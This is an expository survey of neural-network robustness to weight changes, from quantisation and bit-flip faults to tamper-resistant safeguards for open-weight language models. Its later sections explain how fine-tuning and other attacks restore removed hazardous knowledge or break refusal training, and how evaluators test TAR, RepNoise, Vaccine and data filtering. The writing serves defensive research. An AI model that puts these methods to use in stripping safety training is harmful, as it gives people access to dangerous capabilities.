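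The paper presents the results on the new test sets as evidence of generalisation, and its two methods do beat the other robust ones. But the ordinary network beats them all, although it has almost no pointwise robustness. It scores higher on the original test set and also loses less on CIFAR-10.1, dropping 6.0 points, compared with 8.9 for the convex-map network and 9.8 for the network with standard adversarial training.

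Results on corrupted images are mixed. Standard adversarial training loses 4.4 points at the mildest level of corruption and gains 1.7 at the most severe, where multi-start ascent gains 6.1 and the convex map 5.5. Some transfer is plausible because noise and blur alter an existing image pixel by pixel, as the training attacks do. New photographs of the same kinds of object are not altered copies of existing images, and all the robust networks did worse on them than the ordinary one.

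## When is a model robust to changes in its parameters?

A network that works well on the computer that trained it can fail on another device because its weights are slightly different there. Engineers change weights to make a model smaller or faster, and imperfect hardware introduces errors into them.

| Cause | Effect on the weights | What picks the change |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Every weight moves to the nearest value on a coarse grid | A rounding rule |
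| Pruning | Some weights, or whole layers, disappear | An algorithm that tries to limit the damage |
| Analog noise | Every weight shifts a little | Chance |
| Memory faults | Flipped bits alter a few weights, by a little or a lot | Chance or an attacker |

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), round weights to a grid that runs from −2^(d−2)·q to 2^(d−2)·q in steps of q, where d is the number of bits. If a layer's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, four bits give nine grid values 0.025 apart, so rounding moves a weight by up to 0.0125. With eight bits, the maximum is about 0.0008.

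Analog chips save energy by storing each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg et al., 2026) lists circuit noise, manufacturing differences and slow drift among the unavoidable errors in such chips. Retraining also changes a model's weights, but its purpose is to produce new behaviour.

As with inputs, random changes to a model's parameters do much less harm than worst-case changes of the same length, because only a small component of a random change points in the most harmful direction. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million weights, that component is typically only about 1/√11,000,000, or 1/3,300, of the change's length.

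### One change for all inputs, or one for each

A memory fault leaves the network with a single new set of weights, which it then uses on every input. The relevant quantity is the worst average loss that one shared change Δ can cause. Many bounds instead let each input have its own worst change, which can only give a higher figure:

sup over Δ of E[ℓ(θ + Δ; z)] ≤ E[sup over Δ of ℓ(θ + Δ; z)].

For any allowed Δ, the loss under Δ on each input is at most the worst loss that any allowed change causes on that input. Averaging over the inputs preserves the inequality, so the average loss under Δ is at most the right side. This holds for every allowed Δ and therefore for the supremum, which proves the claim.

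The two sides can differ greatly. Suppose the classifier with weights (3, 4) receives the inputs (2, 1) and (−1, 2) equally often, and both have the label +1. Flipping the first prediction takes a weight change of length 4.47, and flipping the second takes one of length 2.24. These changes are perpendicular, so flipping both at once takes a change of length √(4.47² + 2.24²) = 5. With a budget of 4.5, a single change shared by both inputs can cause an error rate of at most 50 per cent, but choosing the worst change separately for each input gives an average error rate of 100 per cent.

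A bound on the right side therefore also holds for a shared fault, but it may be pessimistic. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, define the error rate this way, counting an input as an error if any allowed weight change makes the network misclassify it.

For random noise, the two averages are equal because the order of averaging doesn't matter. Sharing still makes the outcome more variable, since one bad chip can give wrong answers on many inputs.

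### How an error passes through the layers

The small ReLU network used earlier to illustrate bounds on the robust radius also shows how weight changes in different layers combine. At the input (1, 0.5), its hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) equal 0.5 and 1.5. Let h₂ be the score for "yes" and h₁ the score for "no", so the margin is 1. Suppose every weight can change by up to ε, including the zero weights that connect each hidden unit to the other label.

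- If only the first layer changes, each hidden unit can move by ε(1 + 0.5) = 1.5ε. The worst change raises h₁ and lowers h₂, which leaves a margin of 1 − 3ε.
- If only the last layer changes, each score can move by ε(0.5 + 1.5) = 2ε. The two scores can move in opposite directions, so the margin falls to 1 − 4ε.
- If both layers change, altered weights multiply altered hidden values. The margin is (1 − 2ε)(1.5 − 1.5ε) − (1 + 2ε)(0.5 + 1.5ε), which simplifies to 1 − 7ε.

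The label therefore stays the same for changes below 0.333 in the first layer, 0.25 in the last, and 0.143 in both together. These limits are exact because each hidden unit has its own weights, so both units can reach their worst values at the same time. When the input changed instead, the same kind of interval calculation gave only half the true radius.

Tsai and colleagues extend this calculation to deeper networks. Suppose the weights in layer N of an L-layer network can each change by ε. Let z be the list of numbers entering that layer, and let wᵢ and wⱼ be the last-layer weights for two labels. For each layer k, let rₖ be the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit. For any layer before the last, the margin between the two labels falls by at most

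ε · ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₁ · ‖z‖₁ · rₙ₊₁ · … · r_{L−1},

where the subscript n stands for N and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Each factor corresponds to a step in the network. A unit in layer N moves by at most ε‖z‖₁, each later layer multiplies the error by at most its r, and the last layer turns it into a difference between two scores. In the small network, the formula gives ε · 2 · 1.5 = 3ε.

When all layers change, Tsai and colleagues add up the layers' contributions, using the largest values that the earlier changes could produce for each z. For the small network, the sum is 7ε + 6ε². This guarantees that the label stays the same for ε up to 0.129, slightly below the true limit of 0.143.

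The bound becomes much looser with depth. If r is 5 in each of eight intermediate layers, the bound allows an error in an early layer to grow by a factor of 5⁸, or about 390,000, but real errors rarely grow as much as possible in every layer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), which gives formulas for the smallest weight change that breaks a prediction, criticises the earlier bounds as far less precise for this reason.

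### Training on the bound

Tsai and colleagues add two terms to the ordinary classification loss:

loss = classification loss + λ · (largest possible fall in the margin) + μ · (sum of weight norms).

The λ term is the paper's multi-layer bound. The μ term adds up, over the layers, the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit and the largest sum leaving any unit. The theory suggests that when these sums are large, the gap between training and test performance under weight changes is wider.

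The tests on the trained networks used 200 steps of gradient ascent to search for harmful weights. When each weight could move by 0.005, a four-layer MNIST network trained with the robust loss had an accuracy of 50.2 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small convolutional network, with μ set to 0.0001 for the robust versions.

| CIFAR-10 network | Unchanged weights (%) | Changes up to 0.001 (%) | Changes up to 0.0025 (%) |
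|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.73 | 13.08 | 10.00 |
| λ = 0.0004 | 51.10 | 33.90 | 11.58 |
| λ = 0.00045 | 47.28 | 36.82 | 16.53 |
| λ = 0.0005 | 42.71 | 38.68 | 11.50 |

The robust networks lose between 8 and 16 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. At 0.0025, most of them have an accuracy close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

Tsai and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training on the weights, which left accuracy near chance at every level they tested. The adversary and the training step both change the weights and can interfere with each other, whereas in adversarial training on inputs, the adversary changes the image.

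Their loss function also made the network more robust to rounding its weights. When the weights were stored in two bits, accuracy fell by 85.1 points for the ordinary network and 28.7 points for the robust one.

### Certified limits

Weng and colleagues adapted the linear bounds used for input verification to weight changes. If only one layer's weights change, that layer's inputs are constant, so its sums are linear in the weights. A verifier can then handle changes to the weights as it would changes to an input. Binary search finds the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. If two layers change, the second multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain inputs, so Weng and colleagues switched to interval bounds there.

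They compared their certificates with a fault attack that alters one layer so that chosen images get chosen labels, while trying to keep all other images' labels the same. The table shows the results for a ten-layer MNIST network.

| Layer changed | Certified change per weight | Largest change the attack made | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 21,000 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 1,800 |
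| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 170 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 9 |

The certified change falls by a factor of about 4,000 between layer 10 and layer 7, and Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The attack's changes also shrink, but by less than half. Most of the fall in the certified change is therefore probably due to the bounds losing precision as they pass through more layers, which Weng and colleagues also mention.

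The attack lowered overall accuracy only from 97.8 to about 94 per cent. Under a definition based on average loss, with a tolerance of five points, this network would count as robust even though the attacker had changed the chosen labels. For a targeted attack, the definition must cover the predictions on the images at risk.

The certified changes are also too small to cover much ordinary rounding. In the grid example, eight-bit rounding changed weights by up to 0.0008, more than the certified change for layers 7 to 9. Weng and colleagues instead use the certificates to guide rounding. For each layer, they compute certificates on 100 training images and limit how much rounding can change the weights, for example to the median certified change. For an eight-layer network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, this improved test accuracy by around 10 per cent.

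The improvement is not a guarantee, because half of the sampled images have certificates below the median. Moderately larger limits reduce accuracy only slightly. A six-layer network rounded to six bits was 83 per cent accurate when the limit was the largest certificate in the sample, 82.7 per cent at twice that limit and 76.1 per cent at ten times that limit.

### One function, many sets of weights

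Multiplying the weights (3, 4) by ten changes no prediction and no input's distance from the boundary. But it raises the size of the smallest weight change that flips the label at (2, 1) from 4.47 to 44.7. Dividing that size by the length of the weight vector, which rises from 5 to 50, gives 0.894 in both cases.

For any positive α, ReLU(αz) equals αReLU(z), so multiplying the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by α and dividing the second by α also leaves the output unchanged for every input. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to challenge common measures of sharpness. Rescaling the small network with α = 10 gives very different tolerances.

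| Largest safe change at (1, 0.5) | Original weights | First layer × 10, last layer ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 0.333 | 3.33 |
| Last layer only | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Both layers | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| Both layers, as a share of each weight's size | 20% | 20% |

Dinh and colleagues prove that the effect can be arbitrarily large. They measure sharpness by the largest rise in loss within a ball of radius ε around the weights, divided by one plus the original loss. If α is chosen so that the first layer's weight vector has length ε, the ball includes the point where all these weights are zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The worst loss in the ball is therefore at least that of the best constant function, however flat the region around the original weights was.

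Measures of curvature have the same defect. Rescaling divides the second derivatives for first-layer weights by α², so a small α makes them very large. The volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant has a different defect. It is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero.

Dinh and colleagues questioned the claim that networks at flat minima do better on new data. Since rescaling changes sharpness but not predictions, sharpness alone can't explain performance. But sharpness does matter if the network runs on a chip that adds noise of a fixed absolute size to every weight, because the rescaled network tolerates less of this noise than the original. An engineer could choose α to suit the chip, although for the small network the best choice raises the joint tolerance only from 0.143 to 0.144.

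Pointwise and distributional robustness depend only on the function that the network computes. Parametric robustness also depends on how the weights represent that function, so it can change even when the function doesn't. Dinh and colleagues point out that changing the units of the input causes a similar problem. But a camera fixes the scale of its pixels, whereas the scale of a layer's weights depends on an arbitrary choice about how to store them.

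This also affects comparisons between training methods, since a fixed budget per weight threatens a network with larger weights less. Tsai and colleagues found that their robust network's weights were more concentrated around zero than the ordinary network's, so larger weights don't appear to explain its advantage.

### Measures that ignore the scale

The simplest remedy is to limit each weight's change relative to its own size, as "adaptive sharpness" measures do (last row of the table). *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) uses one that also rescales the network's scores to a standard length before computing the loss. Without that step, multiplying every score by ten would change the cross-entropy loss even though the predicted labels stay the same.

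*Minimum sharpness* (2021) defines sharpness as the lowest total curvature over all rescalings of the layers. Suppose the curvature is 4 in the first layer and 1 in the second. Rescaling by α changes the total to 4/α² + α², which is 5 at α = 1 and 100.04 at α = 10. The minimum is 2√(4 · 1) = 4, whichever rescaled version of the network one starts from.

Other measures differ in which reparameterizations leave them unchanged. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a measure for each hidden unit that stays the same when a single unit, rather than a whole layer, is rescaled. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure that stays the same when layers are rescaled but can change under non-linear reparameterizations.

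*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) takes a more general approach, using Fisher information to measure a small parameter change by how much it alters the model's output probabilities. The result doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized, provided the distance measure is transformed along with the parameters. But this approach is less useful for judging hardware, because a chip's noise doesn't depend on how sensitive the model is to it.

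A sharpness measure that avoids the scaling problem can still predict test performance badly. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* cites a large comparison by Andriushchenko and co-workers, who found a clear positive correlation only in restricted settings and warned against blanket claims that flat minima generalise better.

### Training with noisy weights

Jacobson and colleagues scale their noise to the largest weight in each filter, a group of weights that the network applies together. This imitates an analog chip, which fits the weights into a fixed range of conductances. Because the noise grows with the weights, training can't reduce its effect simply by scaling them up.

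One experiment compared two ways of training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Random-weight training adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights for each batch of images and computes the update from the noisy network. Worst-case training, known as sharpness-aware minimisation, computes the update after moving the weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss. The tests used random noise, and each result is an average over ten draws of noise and three trained networks.

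| Accuracy (%) at test noise of | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.24 | 71.95 | 56.21 | 47.09 |
| Random, constant strength | 77.65 | 76.26 | 71.04 | 61.36 |
| Random, rising strength | 78.26 | 77.00 | 72.43 | 65.27 |
| Worst-case, constant strength | 79.12 | 76.82 | 66.51 | 53.61 |
| Worst-case, rising strength | 79.49 | 77.13 | 68.11 | 60.24 |

Each entry for the modified methods is the best result from several settings, so those methods look somewhat better than they would with a setting chosen in advance. Without noise, the ordinary network scores 79.31 per cent.

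Worst-case training does better than random training under weak noise but worse under strong noise. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the reversal to large worst-case moves during training, which quickly drive the weights into flat regions where the gradient is tiny, so learning stalls before the loss is low. The largest moves they tried left only 19.0 per cent accuracy at a noise level of 0.07. Starting with small moves and increasing them reduces the problem, because the network can first learn the task. The same effect might explain why adversarial weight training failed for Tsai and colleagues, though nobody has tested this.

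Jacobson and colleagues also question the custom of training with the noise level expected in use. They derive a bound of the form

noisy loss on new data ≤ noisy loss on training data + h(‖w‖²/σ²),

where w is the list of weights, h is an increasing function and σ is the training noise, which must exceed the test noise. Raising σ makes the first term larger and the second smaller, so the bound can be lowest when the training noise is stronger than the test noise.

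The evidence for this on CIFAR-100 is modest. At a test noise of 0.02, the best setting with training noise stronger than the test noise beat the matching setting by a negligible 0.01 points. At 0.07 the gain was 2 points, but accuracy varied between draws of noise with a standard deviation of almost 3. The results on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, are more persuasive. The strongest training noise gave the worst fit to the training images but the best test accuracy at every noise level, as one would expect if strong noise helps the network generalise.

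Finally, they simulated two kinds of analog memory. Resistive memory (RRAM) has large errors, and SONOS, a type of flash memory, has errors about a tenth as large.

| Accuracy on the simulated chip (%) | RRAM | SONOS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.61 | 79.31 |
| Random, best constant strength | 73.96 | 78.95 |
| Random, rising strength | 74.33 | 78.89 |
| Worst-case, best constant strength | 68.42 | 80.28 |
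| Worst-case, rising strength | 66.16 | 80.84 |

On RRAM, random training recovers more than half of the accuracy that the ordinary network loses. On SONOS, the ordinary network loses no accuracy, scoring 79.31 per cent both with and without noise. Worst-case training therefore improves general accuracy there, not robustness to the chip's errors.

### Pruning and single weights in language models

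Gaussian noise spreads a change over all the weights, but pruning and memory faults concentrate it on some of them. *PIP* (2025) removes whole layers from language models and measures the damage by perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the words that come next. For OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights, perplexity rose from 16.9 to 20.4 with 12.5 per cent pruned, 38.7 with 20.8 per cent and 98.9 with 29.2 per cent. The heaviest pruning reduced memory use by 27 per cent. Perplexity rose much faster than memory use fell, so a test at light pruning would have poorly predicted the result at heavy pruning.

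The size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, which keeps the total change to the parameters as small as possible for a given number of deletions. Yet it usually gave the highest perplexity of the methods compared in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023). Wanda, a pruning method that also uses the size of the inputs each weight multiplies, kept perplexity close to the original for most models, but Falcon 7B's rose from 19.9 to 85.7.

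Some models depend heavily on individual weights, which Yu and co-workers named "super weights". *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that such weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two openly published language models. But deleting the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm, even though Qwen's largest were bigger than OLMo-1B's (1.20 against 0.83). Super weights therefore can't be identified by size, and Qwen and Gemma might still have critical weights elsewhere. The paper attributes the difference to patterns of unusually large activations, the numbers that pass between layers.

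The difference in harm between random faults and deliberate attacks is especially large when a model has critical weights. A random fault in a model with 7 billion weights has a one in 7 billion chance of hitting a particular critical weight, whereas an attacker who can choose the location would target it.

A flipped bit can also make an ordinary weight harmful. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, five exponent bits set the power of two that scales the rest of the number. Flipping the highest of these in a weight of 0.02 multiplies it by 65,536, giving about 1,311. Flipping the lowest bit of the number changes the same weight by only about 0.000015. Good accuracy under small Gaussian noise is therefore weak evidence that a model will tolerate a flip in its highest exponent bits.

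Different defences suit such faults. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair a single flipped bit. Checking that no weight exceeds the largest value found after training would catch the jump to 1,311. Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage, because one flip can then change a weight by at most about half of the range. However, an integer weight that changes by that much still passes the range check, and the model's output can still be wrong if it depends on that weight.

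## Can a safeguard survive someone retraining the model?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also try to remove dangerous knowledge. Both safeguards depend on the model's parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples of the forbidden behaviour. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it persists when someone deliberately changes the parameters.

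A company that keeps the parameters on its own servers has other protections, such as screening requests and answers or closing a user's account. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that these don't work for published parameters, because users run the model themselves. The developer can't recall published copies, so the safeguard also has to withstand attacks that people devise after the release.

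### A budget instead of a ball

A threat model for hardware faults or rounding can limit the size of the weight change. Someone who retrains a model has no such limit and could even replace all its parameters with those of an unprotected model. No safeguard can survive every possible change, so the threat model has to limit the attacker's data, computing power and skill instead.

Let A(B) be the set of attacks that a budget B allows, and let a(θ) be the parameters after attack a. A safeguard is tamper-resistant up to B if

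H(a(θ)) ≤ τ for every a in A(B),

where H measures harmful behaviour and τ is the highest acceptable level. The length of the change doesn't appear in this condition. A short change may be hard to find without the right data, while ordinary training may easily produce a long one.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example budget. Each step updates the parameters once, on one batch of text. They exclude attackers who would use a large fraction of the computing power used for the original training, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards. They also require the protected model to remain useful, because replacing all the parameters with noise would satisfy the condition on H, much as a classifier that gives every input the same label is pointwise robust at every input.

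*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares a claim that a safeguard survives retraining to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so it specifies the attacker's time, equipment and skill. Skill is the hardest of these to specify for attacks on language models. A forum post titled *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if an AI model can do the engineering for the attacker, tamper resistance is largely a matter of increasing the resources an attack requires.

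### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

A safeguard can be designed to keep the model refusing harmful requests or to keep it from regaining knowledge it has lost. Tamirisa and colleagues measure refusal by how often attacked models comply with requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. They measure knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to build one, so the score is only a proxy for danger.

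A small linear model shows why hidden knowledge is easier to recover than missing knowledge. Suppose the model's answer to a question x is

g · (k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + k₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀),

where the thousand coefficients k hold its knowledge and g acts as a gate. If the safeguard sets g to 0, every answer is 0, but a single example with the correct answer is usually enough to work out the old value of g. If the model never learned the coefficients, an attacker needs at least a thousand examples to determine them. Both models answer 0 to everything before the attack, so testing their answers can't tell them apart.

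Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model, but most seem only to block access to it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight such methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table gives results for four of the methods, with the score after the most effective of six tampering attacks. MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's conversational answers out of 10.

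| Model | Biology score on WMDP before attack (%) | After the best tampering attack (%) | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Tampering attack resistance (TAR) | 28 | 36 | 1.2 |

For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. A model could hardly learn that much biology in one step, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. TAR resisted retraining much better, but its conversation score was very low.

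### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR by extending adversarial training from altered inputs to altered parameters. For hazardous knowledge, it works as follows:

1. An initial safeguard pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps.
3. The method measures how well the attacked copy predicts hazardous text and calculates a parameter change that would make its predictions less certain.
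4. It applies that change to the original model, together with a second change that preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

The method repeats the last three steps 750 times, with different simulated attacks. In symbols, it looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ · (average of L₁(a(θ)) over the simulated attacks a) + λ₂ · L₂(θ),

where L₁ is low if the attacked copy remains ignorant and L₂ is low if the original model still works. Calculating exactly how a change in θ affects the result of 64 training steps would be expensive. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed amount to θ, so a change that helps at the attacked parameters can be applied directly to the original ones.

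The choice of L₁ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell. Rewarding uncertainty, meaning predictions spread evenly over the possible next words, eventually hindered the simulated attack at every step.

They tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The table compares TAR with the most resistant of four other methods. They measured ordinary knowledge with MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, leaving out the subjects closest to the hazardous one.

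| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP score without a safeguard (%) | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Best other method, average after attacks (%) | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| TAR before attacks (%) | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, average after attacks (%) | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Ordinary knowledge, without a safeguard → with TAR (%) | 67.3 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 56.5 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

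The average 10.6-point loss of ordinary knowledge understates the damage. Che and colleagues measured a similar drop on MMLU, from 64 to 54 per cent, but also found that their TAR models often struggled with basic fluency. A multiple-choice test like MMLU can miss this problem because it doesn't require fluent writing. Che and colleagues conclude that TAR's resistance to fine-tuning is unremarkable, given how little general ability remains.

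TAR was less effective at protecting refusal. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the protected model complied with an average of 63.9 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. Before the attacks, the protected model scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

### Making refusals less sensitive to change

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) considers a weaker attacker who uses a company's fine-tuning service. The attacker uploads training examples, some of them harmful, but the company runs the training and keeps the parameters. The company doesn't know the examples in advance, so it has to prepare the model before they arrive.

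If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the layer's output shifts by ΔW·x. Huang and colleagues found that such shifts grew with the share of harmful examples, and they suspect that the shifts are what break the safeguard. Their method trains the model to give safe answers even when its activations shift. Each training step has two passes:

- The first pass finds the direction in which shifting the activations would most increase the loss on safe answers. Layer l receives the shift ρ · gₗ/‖g‖, where gₗ is the gradient for that layer and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradients of all layers together. The total shift therefore has length ρ.
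- The second pass computes the loss with the shifted activations and updates the parameters to lower it.

This resembles sharpness-aware minimisation but shifts the activations instead of the weights. The direction of the shift matters, as it does with weight noise. In one comparison, gradient-based shifts gave 49.0 per cent unsafe answers and 93.6 per cent accuracy on the user's task, while random noise gave 56.0 and 73.8 per cent.

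In the main test, users fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples of classifying film reviews by sentiment, with some harmful examples mixed in.

| Harmful share of the examples (%) | Unsafe answers, ordinary alignment (%) | Unsafe answers, Vaccine (%) | Task accuracy, ordinary → Vaccine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6 | 42.4 | 94.2 → 92.6 |
| 5 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 94.8 → 93.0 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 94.4 → 93.8 |
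| 20 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 94.2 → 95.0 |

The safeguard was weak even before any user fine-tuning, when the Vaccine model gave unsafe answers to 43.8 per cent of the test requests. Vaccine limits how much fine-tuning raises that rate, but its advantage shrinks from 9.8 percentage points when 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data is harmful to 3.4 points when 20 per cent is. Huang and colleagues argue that a company screening uploads could more easily spot a large share of harmful data. But the publisher of an open-weight model can't screen the data others use to fine-tune it, and an attacker can use only harmful examples.

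The second pass roughly doubles the time per alignment step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, but the company has to align the model only once. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) shifts the activations of only selected layers to save memory. It describes the original method's memory overhead as significant, although Huang and colleagues found that the method needed just 0.12 gigabytes more than the 38.45 needed for ordinary alignment.

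### Keeping hazardous text out of the training data

A model that never saw hazardous material should resemble the linear model with missing coefficients. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. Their filter has two stages:

1. A list of key terms, drawn from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, flags every training document that contains at least two of them. About 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training met this condition.
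2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and removes those that it judges hazardous.

The first stage takes little computing power because it only looks up words. The second stage, a classifier, used an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. In the main training phase, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, accepting that this also discarded harmless biology. They used the classifier in one version of the final phase, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent.

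WMDP had to be changed before it could measure ignorance, because a model that knows no biology can score 46 per cent on the biology questions, well above chance, by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model doesn't see the options together and must assign the highest probability to the right answer. The filtered models scored close to chance on this version, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

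The largest fine-tuning attacks ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of hazardous biology text. The filtered models resisted these attacks substantially better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after ordinary training that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering improved on existing methods by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge.

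Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used about 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training, which used 550 billion tokens. The experiments don't show what an attacker could achieve with ten times as much suitable text, which would still be well under 1 per cent of the original amount.

Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking made their answers worse, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the text can also read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds.

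A developer has to choose filtering before the main training begins. O'Brien and colleagues also used modest models, which they trained only until the unfiltered version scored 50 per cent on the original biology questions. A more capable model might work out more of the missing material from the remaining data. Adding false biology documents to the final phase of training was meant to strengthen the effect, but it failed to do so and often raised scores for hazardous knowledge.

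### How the test settings affect the result

Qi and colleagues repeated the published tests of TAR and RepNoise, a method that makes a model's activations on harmful questions more like random noise. The developers of RepNoise had reported that their model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their software always presented the examples in the same order, but Qi and colleagues shuffled the order and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the most harmful run was almost as harmful as an attack on the unprotected model.

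TAR gave a similar result. The original study reported biology scores near chance for two attacks and about 45 per cent for a third. Over five runs with different random seeds, the best score for each of these attacks was above 60 per cent, not far below the unprotected model's. The original figures fell within the range of the new results, so they were genuine but incomplete.

An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If each run independently succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the probability that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Evaluators therefore have to count attempts as part of the attacker's budget, and report the worst outcome for the defender as well as the average.

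Averaging over different attacks can hide failures in the same way. Of the 28 attacks in the version of the TAR study that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 were variations of fine-tuning on a single dataset. Only two used the kind of fine-tuning that largely broke the safeguard. Suppose two attacks restore the model's score to 65 per cent and the other 26 leave it at 26 per cent. The average is 28.8 per cent, close to chance, even though an attacker needs only one of the two that work.

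The test format also affected the results. The first public TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the biology questions in the standard format, but over 45 per cent when Qi and colleagues used the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so the knowledge was still there. At the request of TAR's developers, Qi and colleagues also tested a second version, which didn't have this weakness but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

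Qi and colleagues propose testing whether a model has lost some knowledge by training it on data that doesn't contain that knowledge. If the knowledge comes back, the model fails. RepNoise failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and TAR failed after fine-tuning on biology text that its developers had chosen as safe to retain. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models passed with encyclopedia text, which is an easier test than biology text.

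Tamirisa and colleagues have since narrowed their claim from resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, in the version that Qi and colleagues tested, to resistance to hundreds. In the later version, they also acknowledge that protection varies with the kind of attack and depends on which attacks the training simulated. They expect that future work could easily fix these weaknesses and report that training against a known weakness can remove it, but such training only covers attacks the developer has thought of.

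Qi and colleagues checked their versions of both methods with the original developers. They accept that such defences may still make an attack take more effort in some cases. They also see value in protection against accidents, since fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can unintentionally remove its safeguards.

### Attacks that need no retraining

Recent evaluations show that a safeguard may fail even if it resists fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked protected models without any fine-tuning. On three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. The defences' designers had assumed that an attacker would need to teach the model harmful behaviour, but pretrained models already contain much of the relevant knowledge.

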